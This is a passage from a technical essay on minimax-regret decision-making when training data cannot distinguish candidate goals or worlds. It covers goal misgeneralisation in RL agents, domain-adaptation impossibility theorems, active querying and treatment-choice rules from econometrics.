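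When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL failed in the main experiments, where its edits could not create them. It succeeded when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, because the game then supplied the true reward for each new level.

Now suppose there is no such game and people have scored only levels with cheese in the corner. An adversary could still move the cheese, but something would have to score the mouse's behavior on the new level. If a fitted reward did this and gave 1 for reaching the corner, a mouse that went straight to the corner would have zero regret on every level, so the adversary would find no failures.

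New levels without rewards don't solve this problem either. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved. In one example, it turned back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck. But if the true goal had been to reach the end, those levels would have looked the same and the agent would have behaved the same way. Its success therefore depended either on a built-in preference for the coin or on behaviour that served both goals.

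Behaviour that serves both goals is sometimes easy to find. In the corner maze, a visit to an empty corner does not end the game. Suppose a mouse is 12 steps from both the corner and the cheese, which are 20 steps apart. If the goal is the cheese, then with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, going straight there is worth 0.989 and going to the corner first is worth 0.969. A mouse that knew the rules but not the goal could therefore visit the corner and then the cheese, and lose at most 0.02 under either goal. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses 0.989 if the goal is the cheese, and most of this regret comes from committing to one goal rather than from the ambiguity itself.

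In the dish maze, the game ends as soon as the mouse touches either object, so it can't reach both. If each object is 12 steps away, minimax regret is about 0.49. Both levels count as distinguishing, because the definition requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy goal does badly under the true goal.

### What a learner's bias is evidence of

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour instead of shape.

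How the agent's observations are encoded can change the bias. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, which made the dish more prominent in the input without adding information. When they encoded the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. More copies made domain randomisation much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The first theorem cannot predict this difference, because neither the goals nor the share of distinguishing levels had changed.

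Describing a trained system as having a single goal can even be misleading. In the CoinRun agents, the *actor*, which chose actions, had learned to move right, while the *critic*, which estimated future reward, had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved on through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far.

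Like the sorting system's built-in preference for weight over colour, these preferences are not evidence about the true goal if the training data have the same distribution in both worlds. The learner is then equally likely to show them whichever goal is correct:

P(agent follows colour | colour is the goal) = P(agent follows colour | shape is the goal).

Repeating the experiment a thousand times would measure this probability more precisely, but the two sides would still be equal. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the yellow gem misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines. If a mistake adds D to the agent's regret under either goal, and the agent chooses the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in deployment, its regret is 0.11D when the goal is colour and 0.89D when the goal is shape.

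A learning algorithm's bias can be evidence about the correct rule if something connects the two. Suppose engineers tried several algorithms in 20 earlier warehouses where they knew the correct rule, and kept one that had favoured it in 18 of them. The algorithm's choice in the new warehouse is then some evidence about the correct rule there, to the extent that the new warehouse resembles the earlier ones. This evidence comes from the earlier warehouses, whose records are now part of the training data.

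### Irrelevant cues in language models

The agents in these experiments learned small games from scratch, so the shares of informative levels they needed may not apply to language models. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) examines a related weakness in these models, whose choices can depend on features of a problem that do not affect the payoffs.

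The experiments used seven standard problems from experimental economics, such as dividing money or choosing between lotteries, each written in many versions with the same payoffs but different wording. A simple rule was fitted to a language model's answers on some versions to predict its choices from the payoffs alone. On a new version, this rule often predicted worse than a rule fitted directly to that version, which indicates that the wording affected the choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, was less affected than the others. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

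Dong and colleagues point out that if the payoffs determine a single best choice, a model that answers two versions of a problem differently must be wrong in at least one of them. We can also calculate a minimum for its total regret. Suppose the best choice is worth at least Δ more than any other, and the total variation distance between the model's choice distributions in the two versions is t. Then the two probabilities of a wrong choice add up to at least t, so the regrets add up to at least Δt. For example, if a model picks one of two lotteries 70 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another, and the better lottery is worth 10 more, its regrets add up to at least 3, whichever lottery is better.

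Dong and colleagues did not control the models' training data, so their results do not show why the wording mattered. One possible cause is that some phrases appeared with certain payoffs in that data. To test this, an experimenter would have to train a model on data in which a phrase and a payoff always occur together, then test it on cases where they do not, as Langosco and colleagues did with colour and shape.

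## Information and assumptions that shrink the bound

Lowering the bound requires making a premise of the two-world proof false. The learner can get information beyond the original training data from deployment data, answers to questions, and trials of new actions. It may also have a way of declining to act that does tolerably well in both worlds. Assumptions remove worlds from S.

### Deployment inputs without labels

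Finding out which situations a learner will face is often much easier than finding out the right response to them. A hospital, for example, can collect scans from a new machine long before anyone has diagnosed the patients. In *domain adaptation*, a learner receives labelled examples from a *source* distribution and must label inputs from a *target* distribution. The usual assumption is *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not.

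Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner can do no better than a coin toss, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it has. Their construction alternates source and target inputs along a line, like odd- and even-numbered houses on a street. Suppose an inspector has dug up the pipes of every odd-numbered house and found only copper. The learner has these results and all the even-numbered addresses, and must predict which of the even-numbered houses have lead pipes. Its data would be the same whether none of them do or all of them do.

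The conditions look favourable:

- Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because each house has only one kind of pipe.
- The source and target inputs are similar. Any stretch of the street contains almost the same share of the odd-numbered houses as of the even-numbered ones, and the shares never differ by more than one in a thousand.
- In each world, a very simple rule is right about every even-numbered house.

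Nevertheless, the inspection results and the list of addresses have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learner's expected error is at least 1/2 in one of them, as with Zhao's opposite labelling rules. The list doesn't help because it would contain the same addresses whatever the pipes were made of. Nor does assuming covariate shift, which only lets the learner apply inspection results to houses that occur in both samples, and no house does.

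A companion theorem assumes that a single rule does well on both source and target, instead of assuming that their inputs are similar. Suppose the source is the odd-numbered houses, which have copper pipes along the first 97 per cent of the street, lead for the next 2 per cent and copper for the last 1 per cent. The target is the even-numbered houses in that last stretch. The learner considers rules of the form "copper up to some point, lead beyond it". If the target houses have copper, the rule "copper throughout" is right about all of them and wrong about only 2 per cent of the source houses. If they have lead, the rule that changes to lead at 97 per cent is right about all of them and wrong about 1 per cent of the source houses. A rule that does well on both exists either way, but the learner can't tell which rule it is.

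The same street shows the risk of *reweighting*, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Reweighting relies mainly on the odd-numbered houses at the end of the street and predicts copper, whereas an ordinary fit to all the odd-numbered houses predicts lead. Each method is right about every new house in one world and wrong about every new house in the other.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* starts instead from a prior over worlds. It measures how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen both samples, and proves that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on any learner's risk. In the first version of the street, if the two worlds are equally likely, an even-numbered house is still equally likely to have copper or lead no matter how many addresses the learner sees.

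### Sample sizes when source and target overlap

The inspector could avoid this problem by visiting some houses on both sides of the street. Unlimited data would then identify the world, but the number of examples needed can still be enormous. Ben-David and Urner prove this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), even when every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, labels never change, and the learner knows that all target inputs have the same label. One labelled target example would be enough to solve this problem, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020).

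Let N be the number of possible inputs. Suppose we want an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee this for every such problem if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

examples. With ε and δ both at 0.1, a million possible inputs require at least 775 examples. A form with 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and the minimum is about 870 trillion.

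A town of a million houses shows where the square root comes from. Exactly half the houses have copper pipes and half have lead, in no particular pattern. An inspector visits houses at random, and the target consists of either all the copper houses or all the lead ones. The learner has almost no evidence about which it is until some address appears in both the inspection results and the target sample. With s inspections and t target addresses, the average number of matches is st/N, where N is the number of houses. If s and t are both 1,000, the square root of N, the learner can expect one match, which is enough to identify the target.

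Assuming that similar inputs have the same label reduces these numbers, but they remain large when each input has many features. Suppose each input has d features between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/9 apart. Ben-David and Urner's bound then has 10ᵈ in place of N. With 20 features and the same ε and δ, the learner needs at least 7.7 billion examples.

Unlabelled target data can still reduce the need for labelled data. Ben-David and Urner also analyse a method that divides the input space into small boxes, discards the labelled source examples in any box that contains no target input, and fits a rule to the rest. If some rule in a known class is right about the whole target, and the source covers the target well enough, the number of labelled examples needed no longer grows with the number of possible inputs. The number of unlabelled examples needed still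 does, but these are usually much easier to obtain.

Target inputs can also be necessary when the learner is restricted to simple rules. Redko and colleagues describe three inputs on a line whose correct labels are yes, no and yes. A rule with a single cut-off can label at most two of them correctly. The target contains the middle input and one of the outer ones, in equal parts. Without knowing which outer one, every learner restricted to such rules has an expected error of at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. A few unlabelled target inputs remove this error, because the labels are known and only the choice of outer input is uncertain.

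### Asking about the cases that matter

If the learner can get labels for deployment cases, its data no longer has the same distribution in each world. The number of labels it needs to tell the worlds apart depends on how reliable the labels are and on whether it can choose the cases. In the warehouse, a person who knows that the doubt is between colour and weight can immediately select red, heavy parcels. Gaikwad's calibration oracle makes this selection automatically.

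Let r be the probability that an answer is right, and suppose that answers are independent and equally reliable in both worlds. The learner asks an odd number of questions, n, and follows the majority. By symmetry, its probability of choosing the wrong world is the same in both worlds and equals half the overlap, so no other method has a smaller worst-case error. The earlier limit on the overlap gives

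probability of error ≤ ½ · ( 2√(r(1 − r)) )ⁿ.

Adding up the exact probabilities of a wrong majority gives the number of answers needed.

| Reliability of each answer | Answers for an error of at most 1% | Answers for an error of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 133 | 235 |
| 80% | 13 | 21 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

When answers are only slightly better than chance, with reliability r = ½ + g, reducing the error to 1 per cent takes about 1.35/g² answers, or about 13,500 at 51 per cent reliability.

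With 133 answers at 60 per cent reliability, the warehouse's worst-case regret falls from 0.24 to at most 0.008 per parcel. If one training parcel in a thousand is red and heavy, collecting as many useful labels without selection would take 133,000 records on average. If each question reduces welfare by one unit, asking 133 of them lowers the worst-case total loss once the warehouse expects more than about 570 new red, heavy parcels.

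Whether the answers are independent matters as much as how many there are. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone the warehouse asks learned the rule from the same faulty manual and tends to answer wrongly. Then the probability of choosing the wrong world stays at about 5 per cent or more, even after a million questions.

When the task is harder than choosing between two worlds, the learner can combine source and target labels. Redko and colleagues describe an upper bound for learners that minimise a weighted average of source and target errors. Let v be the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way, and let A measure how far apart the source and target are. The weighting that minimises the bound gives the source zero weight once there are about v/A² labelled target examples. With v = 10 and A = 0.1, this happens at about 1,000 examples.

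### Trying actions and seeing what happens

In Yu's example, the learner identified the world by trying the neglected action once. This worked because the learner could see the result and still had time to use what it had learned, but either condition can fail.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent never sees its reward. We can picture two buttons that control a distant machine. In one world, the left button puts the machine in a good state, worth 1, and the right button in a bad state, worth 0. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The agent knows what each state is worth and can change the state at any time, so no mistake is permanent, but it gets no feedback about which state the machine is in.

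Even if the agent presses the buttons a million times and looks at the screen after every press, its data will have the same distribution in both worlds. Each press has a welfare gap of 1 in either world, so minimax regret is 1/2 per press, which the agent achieves by pressing at random.

Kosoy's remedy is to use *instrumental reward functions*, which depend only on differences that the agent could detect through some sequence of actions and observations. For example, a donor may never see the people a charity helps, but someone could go and check. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an estimate that is right on average. The experiment can do damage, though. In one of her examples, opening a shutter shows whether a machine has shaped a piece of metal correctly, but also ruins the shape.

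She also proves an upper bound on regret for a class of problems with instrumental rewards and finitely many observable states. Average regret over the discounted future falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, if experiments take a limited time on average and the long-run loss from being in a bad state is limited. This restriction excludes the two-button pair from S. It also excludes goals about things with no observable effects, and the agent could not learn from any observation whether the person it works for has such a goal.

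Another of her examples concerns irreversible actions. In a version with a ship, an agent loads one crate a day, of type A or B, until it decides to sail. The voyage lasts as many days as the loading did. Each day at sea, the crew opens a random crate, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the contents are useful. Only A crates are useful in one world, and only B crates in the other. The agent gets no reward before or after the voyage.

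The agent can't tell which world it is in until it opens the first crate at sea, when the cargo is already fixed. If we ignore discounting and fix the loading time at 100 days, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 100 for any cargo, so its regret is at least 50 in one of them. Loading equal numbers of each kind of crate keeps the larger of the two regrets down to 50.

The agent can also watch an adviser, who avoids mistakes more strongly the more reward they would lose, and who always has a reasonable chance of taking the best action. These assumptions rule out disasters such as sailing on the first day, but they allow the adviser to toss a coin between the crates each morning, because a wrong crate loses only one day's reward. The adviser then behaves the same way in both worlds, so the agent learns from it only when to sail.

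To help, the adviser must know which crates are useful and let that knowledge affect the loading. Picking the useful type 60 per cent of the time would be enough, since 133 such choices would identify that type with a 1 per cent risk of error. The condition on the adviser would have to rule out small losses in the distant future as well as large ones. This is much more demanding and may be too strong for real advisers to meet.

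### Declining to decide

In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but it may refuse to produce a predictor. Two requirements apply, each with high probability:

- if the learner accepts the deployment sample, its predictor must have a low error at deployment;
- if the deployment inputs come from the training distribution, the learner must accept.

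The second requirement prevents it from always refusing. In the street example, it could notice that one list of addresses contains only odd numbers and the other only even ones, and refuse.

This test cannot detect a shift that changes the labels but not the inputs. The learner has to accept in that case, even though its predictor may be wrong everywhere. Any guarantee of low error therefore needs an assumption that connects the training and deployment labels, for example that one rule from a known class predicts both correctly.

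Refusing is also an action with its own welfare. Suppose it has regret r₁ in world 1 and r₂ in world 2, where the original two actions have welfare gaps D₁ and D₂. Plotting each action's two regrets as a point shows that refusing lowers minimax regret exactly when

r₁/D₁ + r₂/D₂ < 1.

The left-hand side is 0.875 for asking a person about a red, heavy parcel, which is why that option reduced minimax regret from 0.267 to 0.24. Refusing with the same regret in both worlds helps only if that regret is below 0.267.

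Suppose the system leaves such parcels for a night shift whose workers have only the same training records. The proof applies to the workers too, so their worst-case regret is at least 0.267 if they have to choose between the shelf and the floor. Refusing then shifts the loss to them without reducing it. Refusing helps only if the people who receive the case know more, can find out more, or have a safer option.

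Refusing a whole sample can add more regret than it prevents. Suppose that a tenth of the new parcels are red and heavy, that the system sorts the rest correctly, and that sorting a parcel by hand has a regret of 0.2 in either world. Refusing the whole batch gives a regret of 0.2 per parcel. Accepting everything and dividing the red, heavy parcels randomly between the shelf and the floor in the best proportions gives 0.027, and refusing just the red, heavy parcels gives 0.02.

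### Assumptions that training data cannot test

The remaining way to shrink the bound is to assume that one of the worlds is impossible. If two worlds are observationally equivalent and an assumption holds in only one of them, any test on the training data is equally likely to pass in both, so the assumption must be justified by something other than those data.

If a learner's assumption is wrong, the learner has regret in the case it ruled out. For example, a learner that assumes the even-numbered houses have copper pipes makes no errors if they do, but has an error rate of 1 if they don't, which is twice the minimax value.

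**Covariate shift with overlap.** Suppose that labels don't change and that every input is at least C times as common in training as in deployment. For any rule, the inputs on which it is wrong are then at most 1/C times as common in deployment, so

deployment error ≤ training error / C.

With C = 1/2, for instance, a rule with a training error of 1 per cent has a deployment error of at most 2 per cent. The assumption excludes pairs of worlds that differ only on inputs missing from training, such as the pairs in the warehouse and the street. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) notes that the bound can be meaningless if no rule has a small training error. With a training error of 10 per cent and C = 0.05, it is 200 per cent. The paper also notes that requiring a positive C for every input is a strong assumption. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*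 (2019) reports that coverage typically fails in many modern problems where each input has many features.

Training data alone cannot test either part of the assumption. Unlabelled deployment inputs can reveal a gap in coverage, but estimating the ratio for every input may take unrealistically large samples. Checking that the labels haven't changed requires deployment labels.

**Shared structure across environments.** Data from several environments help if whatever they have in common also holds in the new one. Redko and colleagues describe a result for new environments whose inputs are a mixture of those in the training environments. Suppose one warehouse handles only books and its system always correctly chooses the shelf, while another handles only tyres and its system always correctly chooses the floor. In a third warehouse that handles books and tyres in equal numbers, choosing between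 the systems at random is wrong half the time, but using the system from the warehouse where each item is more common is always right.

This assumption excludes worlds where the new warehouse handles unfamiliar goods or has different rules for books. Records from the first two warehouses can show that those two do not share a rule, but cannot show that the third shares it if they do. Even when environments are related, collecting data from more of them is not always enough. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) argues that, in the setting it studies, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate that improves as the total sample across tasks grows.

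**Limits on the size of the shift.** Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives an upper bound for a rule fitted to training data alone. With unlimited data, its deployment error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most

2 × (average change in the labels) + 2 × (total variation distance between the inputs).

If the labels change by at most 0.02 on average and the distance between the inputs is at most 0.05, the excess error is at most 0.14. These limits exclude pairs in which either world differs greatly from training, but they allow smaller differences, so some regret remains. For example, suppose the inputs don't change but the labels of an unknown share k of them may flip, with k below 1/2. A learner that keeps the old labels has an error of k. If the flipped inputs are equally likely to be anywhere, no learner has a lower average error, so minimax regret is exactly k, half of what Tian's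 formula gives.

Ben-David presents another upper bound, which is the sum of the training error, the largest difference between source and target in how often two available rules disagree, and the smallest total error that one rule can have on both. In the first version of the street, the second term is at most 0.001. The third is 0 if the even-numbered houses have copper and 0.999 if they have lead. Assuming that the third term is small therefore amounts to assuming copper, and the learner would have to inspect an even-numbered house to check.

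## Choosing an action when the bound remains

Sometimes a person must act even though nobody can inspect an even-numbered house, there is no safe third option, and no defensible assumption excludes either world. In the econometric problem of *treatment choice*, a planner decides how much of a population should get a new treatment. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, used minimax regret to make this decision from the results of a randomised experiment. Later work covers cases where the planner cannot tell from the data whether the treatment helps or harms, however much data they collect.

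### A known interval

Suppose the planner knows only that the average effect θ of the new treatment lies between −L and U, where L and U are both positive. As in the earlier trial example, treating a share δ of the population gives a regret of θ(1 − δ) if the treatment helps and |θ|δ if it harms. Larger effects mean larger regrets, so the worst cases are the two ends of the interval:

U(1 − δ) if θ = U, and Lδ if θ = −L.

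Treating more people reduces the first regret and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

δ = U/(U + L) and R* = UL/(U + L).

This is the two-world formula with welfare gaps D₁ = U and D₂ = L.

In that example, the effect was 2 in the trial and could differ from the target effect by up to 6, so the target effect was between −4 and 8. Treating a quarter of the people could lead to a regret of 6. The minimax-regret share is 8/12, or two-thirds, which gives a regret of 2.67 at either end of the range.

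If the planner has to treat everyone or no one, worst-case regret is lowest when they treat everyone if the midpoint of the interval is positive and no one if it is negative. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows this for a more general problem. Here the midpoint is 2, so the planner treats everyone, and the worst-case regret is 4. Compared with the best division of the population, this rule multiplies worst-case regret by 1 plus the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger, which is at most 2.

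### Adding sampling noise

A real trial gives only an estimate Y of the effect in the trial population, with standard error σ. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, asked what a planner should do when the estimate is noisy and the target population may differ from the trial population. In his model, the effect may shrink between the trial and target populations, and both effects are bounded. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use the simplest version as an illustration. It drops both features and assumes that the estimate is normally distributed and that the target effect lies within k of the trial effect.

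The solution depends on how k compares with σ.

- If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the planner should treat everyone if the estimate is positive and no one if it is negative.
- If k is larger, the planner should treat a share Φ(Y/σ̃), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and σ̃² = 2k²/π − σ².

With k = 6, σ = 3 and an estimate of 2, the second rule treats 70 per cent of the population.

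The table compares the worst-case regret of the all-or-nothing rule with the minimum that any rule can achieve, for k = 6.

| Standard error of the trial | Treat everyone if the estimate is positive | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 4.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.71 | 3.00 |

Once the standard error is below about 4.8, a larger trial does not reduce minimax regret, and it makes the all-or-nothing rule worse. Suppose the trial effect is −0.3 and the target effect is 5.7. A very precise trial almost always gives a negative estimate, so the planner treats no one and the expected loss is nearly 5.7. A noisy trial effectively randomizes the decision, because its estimate is positive almost half the time, and this cuts the expected loss by almost half.

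*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) describes the second rule as equivalent to adding random noise to the estimate until its standard error reaches the threshold, here about 4.8, and then choosing the action by its sign. When a trial is precise, an all-or-nothing rule picks the same action almost every time, so in some possible world it makes a large mistake almost every time.

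### Yata's general rule

Yata solves the problem for any number of estimates and for unknowns as complicated as a whole curve. The main assumptions are:

- the estimates have normal errors with known variance;
- their expected values, and the welfare difference between the two policies, are linear in the unknowns;
- the admitted worlds form a convex set, so that any mixture of two admitted worlds is also admitted;
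- every admitted world has an admitted mirror image, in which all the effects have the opposite sign.

The proof looks for the hardest pair of mirror-image worlds. Let ω(ε) be the largest welfare difference in any world whose expected data are within a distance ε of zero. Moving the two worlds apart allows a larger welfare difference but also makes them easier to tell apart. With errors of equal size σ, minimax regret is the best compromise between the two:

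R* = max over ε of ω(ε) · Φ(−ε/σ).

The expression on the right is the two-point bound (d/2)(1 − TV). For a mirror-image pair, the separation d is the welfare difference ω(ε), and the overlap 1 − TV is 2Φ(−ε/σ). The strongest two-point bound therefore equals the minimax regret in this class of problems.

For the trial with a standard error of 8, the hardest pair of worlds has trial effects of about 2.2 and −2.2 and target effects of about 8.2 and −8.2. When the standard error is below 4.8, the trial effect is zero in both of the hardest worlds, and the target effects are 6 and −6. These two worlds are observationally equivalent and the welfare gap in each is 6, so minimax regret is half the gap, or 3.

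Yata applied the rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 of 293 nominated villages. The education ministry had scored every village and chosen those with the highest scores. Yata considered whether to build schools in the highest-scoring fifth of the villages that had missed out. No village with such a low score had received a school, so Yata bounded the effect there by assuming a limit on how quickly effects can change as the score falls. For a plausible range of limits, the rule's choice was not to build, because the gain in enrolment would not justify the cost.

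### Three standards for a decision rule

Statisticians often begin by discarding rules that are clearly inferior. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This requirement is useful when the data identify the effect. For example, if a planner has one normally distributed estimate of the effect, the only admissible rules treat everyone when the estimate is above some cut-off and no one when it is below.

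In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification, even one that treats people only if the trial shows harm. Their theorem assumes normal data with known variance, and a continuous range of expected data for which the effect could be either positive or negative. The proof starts by supposing that some rule B is at least as good as a rule A in every world.

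1. Take any expected data for which the effect could have either sign. In the worlds where the treatment helps, B must treat at least as many people on average as A.
2. In the worlds where it harms, B must treat at most as many. The expected data are the same in both cases, so A and B treat the same average share.
3. This is true throughout a continuous range of expected data. With normal errors, two rules whose averages agree throughout such a range must be the same rule.

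A rule that treats people after a trial estimates an effect of −100 can be admissible even when k is 6. Normal data can take any value, so an estimate of −100 has a tiny probability even if the trial effect is close to zero and the target effect is positive. In those cases, the rule does very slightly better than one that treats no one after that estimate, which is enough to make it admissible.

The theorem depends on this feature of the noise. Suppose instead that errors never exceed 1 and that k is 1. An estimate below −2 then proves that the treatment is harmful, and one above 2 proves that it helps. A planner who always treats half the population would do better by using this information, so that rule is not admissible.

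Their second theorem shows that if the status quo has a known welfare and the new policy might be harmful, the maximin rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data. In a world where the new policy is no better, no rule can achieve more than keeping the status quo does. The theorem also covers an uncertain status quo, provided that its lowest possible welfare is the same across all worlds as across those where the new policy is no better. In the trial example, a maximin planner would treat no one even after an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 1, because any rule that sometimes treats people has some chance of doing so when the effect is negative.

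If both policies could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically has the opposite defect and accepts every rule.

The third theorem concerns minimax regret. It uses Yata's assumptions of linearity, convexity and mirror images, and requires a minimax-regret rule of the kind he found, which depends on a single weighted sum of the estimates, treats half the population on average when the expected data are zero, and has its largest regret there. It also requires that the interval for the effect be wide enough compared with the noise, and that some other expected data allow a larger effect than zero does. Then

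- infinitely many rules achieve minimax regret;
- any of them that depends only on this weighted sum, and never treats fewer people when the sum rises, must divide the population or randomise for some data;
- if the upper end of the interval changes smoothly with the expected data around zero, no rule that treats everyone above a cut-off in some weighted sum achieves it.

A planner could technically avoid randomising by basing the choice on an irrelevant detail of the data, as the sorting system did with its first two records. Montiel Olea and colleagues see little value in such rules.

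### A new country

The main example is a government that must decide on a policy using estimates of its effect in other countries. The effect depends in some unknown way on a country's characteristics, but the effects in any two countries differ by at most C times the distance between their characteristics (a *Lipschitz* condition). If country i is at a distance dᵢ from the new country and its effect is μᵢ, the effect in the new country lies between μᵢ − Cdᵢ and μᵢ + Cdᵢ. It must lie in the intervals from all the other countries.

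If Cd₁ for the nearest country is below about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Closer countries and more precise estimates get more weight, and countries beyond a certain distance get none.

If Cd₁ is above that threshold, some minimax-regret rules use only the nearest country. Montiel Olea and colleagues illustrate this with C = 2.5 and two countries on opposite sides of the new one, at distances of 7.5 and 7.9 and with standard errors of 3.9 and 2.4. The new country's effect can then differ from the nearest country's by up to 18.75, far above the threshold of about 4.9. Minimax regret is half of that maximum difference, or about 9.4.

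One minimax-regret rule is the noise-adding rule described above, with k = 18.75. Another rises in a straight line. It treats no one if the nearest country's estimate Y₁ is below −ρ, everyone if Y₁ is above ρ, and in between a share

(Y₁ + ρ)/(2ρ), where ρ = k[1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)].

Here ρ is almost exactly 18.75. The table shows the share of the population that each rule treats.

| Estimate in the nearest country | Noise-adding rule | Straight-line rule |
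|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 77% |
| 20 | 92% | 100% |
| 30 | 98% | 100% |

Any weighted average of the two is also a minimax-regret rule, which is why there are infinitely many.

A fourth theorem shows that the straight-line rule is the *least randomising* of the minimax-regret rules that use the same weighted sum, treat positive and negative evidence symmetrically, and change fastest around zero. This means that it divides the population for the narrowest range of estimates. In the example, it gives everyone the same policy whenever the estimated interval, Y₁ ± 18.75, lies entirely on one side of zero, whereas the noise-adding rule always leaves some people with the apparently worse policy.

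The difference between the rules also affects welfare. If the true effect in the nearest country is 20, the effect in the new one could be as high as 38.75. The worst-case regret is then about 1.0 for the straight-line rule and 3.5 for the noise-adding one. The criterion ranks the rules equally because it depends only on regret in the worst case overall, where the nearest country's effect is zero and both rules have a regret of 9.4.

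For the same reason, both rules can ignore useful evidence. Suppose the estimates are 0 in the nearest country and 30 in the other. If both were exactly right, the second estimate would imply an effect of at least 10.25 in the new country, so the policy would certainly help. But both rules use only the first estimate, so they treat half the population. Their regret can then reach 9.4, which does not increase their worst-case regret because it is already at least that large in other cases.

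As a possible remedy, Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing the data, using only the worlds that remain possible. A related shortcut is to estimate the interval and act as if the estimate were exact. Here the planner would combine both countries' intervals and treat everyone. Montiel Olea and colleagues (2026) recommend this shortcut when the dataset is so large that sampling noise hardly matters. With a small dataset, the estimated interval may be wrong, and the planner loses the exact guarantee.

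The least-randomising rule can also show how much hidden bias a study can tolerate. Suppose a study like the clinic's estimates an effect of 1 with a standard error of 1, and an unrecorded cause could shift the true effect by up to k in either direction. Under the usual analysis, the finding is considered fragile once k exceeds 1, because the interval around the estimate then includes zero. The least-randomising rule still assigns treatment to everyone until k reaches about 1.46. For an estimate of 2, the corresponding limits are 2 under the usual analysis and about 2.10 under the rule.

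### Three answers for one parcel

The three criteria lead to different choices for a red, heavy parcel. As calculated earlier, minimax regret gives the shelf a probability of 0.2 and asking a person 0.8, while maximin gives asking a probability of 6/7 and the floor 1/7.

A Bayesian needs a probability q that colour matters. The expected welfare of each action is then

- shelf: 0.4 + 0.6q;
- floor: 0.8 − 0.6q;
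- asking: 0.6 + 0.1q.

Asking is best if q is between 2/7 (about 0.286) and 0.4. The floor is best if q is below that range, and the shelf is best if q is above it. At even odds, the Bayesian always uses the shelf.

| Rule | Welfare if colour matters | Welfare if weight matters | Worst regret | Average welfare at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Maximin | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.629 |
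| Bayes at even odds | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each rule is best by its own standard. Minimax regret lowers average welfare at even odds by 0.04 but reduces the worst regret from 0.4 to 0.24.

At q = 0.4, one boundary of the Bayesian's range, the shelf and asking have the same expected welfare, so a Bayesian would accept any mixture of them, including the minimax-regret mixture. At the other boundary, q = 2/7, asking and the floor have the same expected welfare, so a Bayesian would also accept the maximin mixture of those two. Each minimax rule is therefore also a Bayes rule, as Wald's result would suggest, but for a probability that comes from the payoffs and not from evidence about couriers or shelves.

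### Should an improbable world decide?

Bayesians object that minimax regret lets a world influence the decision no matter how improbable that world is. Suppose the warehouse manager is 99 per cent sure that weight matters. Always using the floor then has an expected regret of 0.008, while the minimax-regret rule has a regret of 0.24, thirty times as much. It seems perverse to accept that much regret to guard against a possibility the manager gives a 1 per cent chance.

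Defenders of minimax regret can ask where the 99 per cent came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing data x are

P(colour | x)/P(weight | x) = [q/(1 − q)] · [p₁(x)/p₂(x)],

where p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of the data in the two worlds. If the worlds are observationally equivalent, the last fraction is 1 for every possible x, so the odds never change. In most statistical problems, a poor prior matters less and less as data accumulate. Here it determines the decision for ever. Two managers who start at 1 per cent and 99 per cent can read the same million records and still disagree exactly as much as before.

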